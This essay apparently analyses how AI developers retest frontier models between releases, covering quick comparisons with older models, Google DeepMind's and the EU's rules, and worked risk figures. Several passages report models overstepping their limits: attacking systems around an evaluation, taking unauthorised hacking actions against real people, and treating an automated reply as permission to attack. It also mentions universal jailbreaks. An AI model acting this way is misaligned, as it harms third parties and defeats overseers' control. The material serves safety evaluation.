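Test results for filters outside the model partly carry over to a new model. A classifier that reads users' requests receives the same kind of text whichever model will answer. One that reads the answers needs to be retested, because the new model may phrase dangerous information differently or provide kinds of help that the old one couldn't. OpenAI also uses classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. A new model may represent the same idea with different numbers, so the developer can't assume such a classifier will still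 work and may have to retrain it.

Results for any filter also go out of date as attackers improve. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks (prompts that work on many different harmful requests) against the best-defended systems.

Developers need to test refusals again for every new model. Astra was much better than Sol at resisting jailbreaks, but OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become worse again and had to adjust which requests the model refused. A change in refusals alters the total protection even when the filters stay the same. If a model refuses 91.5 percent of jailbreak attempts and a filter catches 95 percent of the rest, about 0.4 percent get through. If the next model refuses only 80 percent, the same filter lets 1 percent through, more than twice as many. Both figures would be higher if the jailbreaks that defeat the model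 also tend to defeat the filter.

Companies often reuse the overall design of their safeguards. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Reusing a design saves work and lets engineers improve a system they understand, but the developer still has to test the safeguards with each model. How the developer can release the model also depends on that test. Bowen and colleagues argue that a developer whose model has dangerous abilities needs highly reliable safeguards before letting customers train it further.

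### Earlier failures as a guide to testing

Older models remain useful for testing behaviour because their failures show evaluators what to look for. Without the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI might not have thought to test whether Astra would attack the systems around an evaluation. OpenAI also keeps the jailbreaks found in earlier models and tries them on each new one.

An older model can also show that the test works. If OpenAI had run its staged test only on Astra, a result of zero might have meant that the opportunity was too hard to notice. Sol took the same opportunity in 56 percent of tests, so a capable model could find it. The comparison is fair only if both models take the same version of the test. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September, it reran GPT-6 Astra on the new versions, according to the change log of the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026).

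Evaluators can use a failure in one company's model to decide what to test in another's. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's hacking evaluations took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had run the task 122 times and found 19 such actions across 10 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol. In September, AISI reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulation, and concluded that information from earlier incidents was valuable for assessing new models.

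This method finds only failures that someone has already seen. AISI called detecting new ones "an urgent and open technical question", and one appeared in its own simulation. According to Help Net Security, Astra often asked for approval for an attack and received an automatic message that left the decision to the model. In some runs it treated that message as permission, even after reasoning that a person probably hadn't written it. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so their results gave evaluators no reason to test how a model would treat such a reply.

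## How can the two be combined, and when does each suit?

A developer can do its slow testing on an older model and keep a short check for the release candidate. Trials with novices and attacks by outside experts then take place while the new model is still in training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Months before the release, test the older model fully and compare the result with an alert threshold.
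2. When the release candidate is ready, run the same quick automated tests on both models and measure the difference.
3. Test the release candidate fully if the difference is material, or if the older model was already near the alert threshold.
4. Whatever the comparison shows, repeat the tests of refusals, honesty and safeguards on the release candidate, because those results don't carry over.

The comparison lets the developer measure the gain instead of forecasting it. In the 100-point example, the older model had to score below 71 because the developer had to allow for a 10-point gain and its uncertainty about that gain. Suppose the quick tests measure the gain with a standard deviation of 3 points, the same as the error in the older model's full test. The combined error is then about 4.2 points. The developer can clear the new model if the older model's score plus the measured gain is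 no more than 100 − 5 − 2.33 × 4.2, or about 85. This is only 3 points lower than the limit of 88 for a full test of the release candidate. If the older model scored 76, the developer could clear an update that gained 4 points, but not a successor that gained 10.

An error of 3 points is optimistic, because the quick tests have to predict how much the model would gain on the slow ones. If the error is 8 points, the limit falls to 75. A comparison that noisy would be a poor replacement for the developer's forecast, which had a standard deviation of 5 points.

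### Google DeepMind's check for material changes

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in April 2026, combines the two strategies. The company runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally, though it can exempt a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. A later version of the same model needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the company also believes this could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

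At the end of a post-training run, staff compare checkpoints with the last one that was fully assessed. They consider the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run light versions of the dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below the critical level.

Checking at this point can catch the post-training gains that a compute-based rule misses. Staff compare each version with the last one assessed in full, as under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, so small gains can't add up unnoticed.

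However, the framework sets no numerical threshold for a material change, and the light versions of the dangerous-capability tests are optional. A model can also improve a lot without a new full assessment if the company thinks its risks are still acceptable. This is sensible for a model far from being dangerous, but the company has to know how far away it is. The company can run its assessments on various checkpoints, so even the compulsory assessment may not test the exact version it releases. If so, the company needs a small buffer for the remaining training.

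### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a stricter rule for comparing models. Companies can choose to follow the Code to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can enforce those obligations from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

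Under the rule, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It decides this separately for each risk, so a model may qualify for biological weapons but not for hacking. The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
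- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
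- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that is likely to make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to think it is greater.

The developer must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model. The Code gives no figure for this margin.

A separate rule requires a safety margin whenever a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. Much like the safety buffers described earlier, this margin must account for later gains in capability, weak elicitation and the chance that attackers get around the safeguards. The developer must detail the margin in its report to the AI Office, so a regulator can question it even if the public sees only a summary.

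When a model qualifies as similarly safe for a given risk, it mostly needs less testing by outsiders. The developer doesn't have to arrange independent evaluations of that risk before release or give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report or make the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for its most capable models.

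The Code doesn't list the developer's own tests among these exemptions. The developer must still assess the model's risks before release, but it can reuse any parts of the model's earlier assessments that still apply. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer, goes further and allows "lighter-touch evaluations" for a qualifying model. METR notes that the draft may not fully comply with the Code.

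The rule is little use for a release that advances the frontier, because the new model can't be materially more capable than the reference model. Small gains can also add up, because the Code doesn't expressly stop a developer from using one qualifying model as the reference for the next. If each of five updates is 2 points better than the last and the developer calls each gain minor, the fifth is 10 points above the original reference. Google DeepMind avoids this by comparing new models with the last fully assessed checkpoint.

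A reference model can also turn out to be less safe than the developer thought. The developer then has up to six months to find another reference or do the work that the exemption let it skip. If it concludes that the newer model's risks are unacceptable, it must act, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

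### When is a quick test enough?

A quick screening test can safely replace a full test if models always reach its warning threshold before they would reach the full test's. This is usually the case when the screening test is an easier version of the same task. When it measures something else, such as knowledge instead of laboratory skill, the developer has to find out how closely the two are related.

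Suppose past results suggest that a model at the danger threshold on a laboratory trial would score 80 percent on a biology quiz, with a standard deviation of 8 points. To keep the chance of missing such a model at 1 percent, the developer has to run the laboratory trial whenever the quiz score exceeds 80 − 2.33 × 8, or about 61 percent. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the cutoff falls to about 45 percent.

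With limits this low, many ordinary models would need a full trial. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, GPT-4o scored 57.4 percent, o1-preview 73.1 percent and human experts 79 percent, according to METR's template for less advanced developers. If the invented limits applied to ProtocolQA, o1-preview would need a full trial under the limit of 61, and both models would need one under the limit of 45. Screening therefore saves the most work for developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

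METR's template sets limits on several easy-to-run benchmarks, well below the scores of human experts and leading models. A developer must start full evaluations if its model exceeds any of these limits, or if it has trained the model specially on chemical or biological data. The second condition is useful because general benchmarks may not reveal what the special training added.

A comparison between two models can fail for the same reason. An update that teaches a model to recover from tool failures may let it finish long hacking tasks that the older model always abandoned, without changing its scores on short questions. The developer therefore needs at least one long task involving tools in each dangerous field.

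Developers should also look at each score separately. If one of ten benchmark scores rises by 30 points and the rest don't change, the average rises by only 3. The Code avoids this problem by requiring every score to be no higher than the reference model's. But if each of ten independent benchmarks has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, comparing two equally capable models will produce at least one false alarm about 40 percent of the time. The developer can reduce false alarms by allowing larger differences, but it will then miss more real gains.

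A model can become less safe without becoming more capable, so changes in behaviour also need to trigger a new assessment. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study published by the European Commission, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks. Under such a scheme, a model that refused harmful requests less reliably could be given a full assessment even if its capabilities hadn't changed.

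### What the saving costs

Suppose a developer makes ten releases a year and a full test takes a team six weeks. Running the full test on every release candidate would take 60 weeks, more than one team has in a year. Under the combined procedure, the team might run the full test on an older model four times a year and spend half a week comparing each release with that model. This would take 24 + 5 = 29 weeks.

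Six weeks is reasonable for a full test, since the Code suggests at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. The saving shrinks each time a comparison leads to a full test. Five extra full tests bring the total to 59 weeks, so if more than half the releases need a full test, the developer would save time by fully testing them all.

Saving this time also increases risk. Suppose each release has a 2 percent chance of jumping unexpectedly past the danger threshold. A full test detects 90 percent of such jumps. The comparison flags 60 percent of them for a full test, so the combined procedure detects 54 percent. Over ten releases, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one dangerous model is about 2 percent with direct testing and 9 percent with the combined procedure. The combined procedure therefore saves the developer 31 test-weeks but adds about 7 percentage points of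 risk.

Without the comparisons, and with a buffer too small for such jumps, the risk would be about 18 percent. The five test-weeks spent on comparisons halve that risk.

A developer that knows which releases are riskiest can do even better by testing those fully. Suppose two of the ten use a new training method and each has an 8 percent chance of a dangerous jump, while the other eight have a 0.5 percent chance each. Fully testing those two brings the total to 41 test-weeks and cuts the risk from 9 percent to a little over 3 percent. The quarterly tests would later catch most of the dangerous models that got through, but the public might have had access to them for up to three months.

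The table compares the three approaches, using the figures from the example with equal risks.

| | Direct testing | Buffer strategy | Combined procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| When evidence arrives | Shortly before release | Months before release | Mostly months before, with a short check at the end |
| What the developer must assume | Good elicitation | Good elicitation, and growth within the buffer | Good elicitation, and quick tests that notice important growth |
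| Chance of wrongly clearing a model in a year | 2% | 18% | 9% |
| Needless delays | Harmless updates wait for a full test | A wide buffer raises alarms about safe models | False alarms in the comparison lead to full tests |
| Test-weeks a year | 60 | 24 | 29, plus 6 for each extra full test |
| Behaviour and safeguards | Full tests of the release candidate | Inferred from the older model | Mainly automated tests of the release candidate |
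| What outsiders need to check the decision | The release candidate's results and the danger threshold | The older model's results, the alert threshold and the growth estimate | Both models' results and the definition of a material change |

### Which strategy suits which release?

A minor update rarely needs a full test if the older model was well below the threshold. The comparison shows whether the update was as minor as the developer intended, and repeating the behaviour tests may reveal weaker refusals. But an update can be important even if the model's weights stay the same. Under the Code, giving a model more tools, or more computation while it answers, may be a reason to reassess it. If a developer knows that such a change undermines its safety argument, the developer must finish a full assessment before releasing the change.

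If the release candidate was trained with a new method, the developer should test it fully, since past gains don't predict the next one. Under the Code, a model with a known difference likely to increase the risk materially would not count as "similarly safe", even if its scores were identical. Evaluators can still use the older model to prepare, by finding faults in their tests, recruiting people for trials and learning what a normal result looks like. They can also test early checkpoints trained with the new method to get some warning before the final model is ready.

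When the older model is already near the danger threshold, comparing its successor with it does little to show whether the successor is safe. If the older model scored 83 in the 100-point example, even a measured gain of 3 points would put its successor over the limit of 85. The developer should plan a full test from the start or prepare safeguards without waiting for one.

Comparison with older models can also show that a new model may be dangerous. Under METR's example policy, a new model counts as having reached the biological danger threshold if it scores about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which were all released with precautionary safeguards. Later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, can overturn this classification. METR acknowledges that benchmark scores don't translate clearly into real-world harm. That matters less here,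 because a mistake is more likely to lead to an unnecessary safeguard than a missing one.

Google DeepMind may change an alert threshold that a model has reached if it judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if a more precise test shows that the alarm came too early. But that conclusion is convenient for the company, as it was for Anthropic under its first policy, so Google DeepMind should publish the evidence along with the new threshold.

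Open weights call for the most caution because a developer can't recall them once they're published, and anyone can remove the model's refusals or train it further. The developer should fully test the exact version it will publish, including after the kind of extra training an attacker might do, and give little credit to safeguards that users can remove. A later test of an older model can't correct a mistake, because copies will already be in circulation.

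The safety margin for a published model also has to cover years of improvements by other people. Suppose better tools and further training add 4 points a year to what the model can do. To keep it below the danger threshold for three years, the developer has to lower the limit for a direct test from 88 to 76. This allowance needn't grow forever, because attackers will probably have stronger open models eventually.

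METR's example policy rules out publishing the weights of a model that has reached the policy's biological threshold, while Google DeepMind's framework lets the company waive its usual security standard for a model that has reached a critical level if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights exceed the risks. Publishing weights is irreversible, so the company would need much stronger evidence for it than for a release it could withdraw.

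A developer can gather some of that evidence by first offering the model through its own service, a step the Code lists as an example of a safety measure. Months of monitored use may reveal abilities the tests missed, while the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model.
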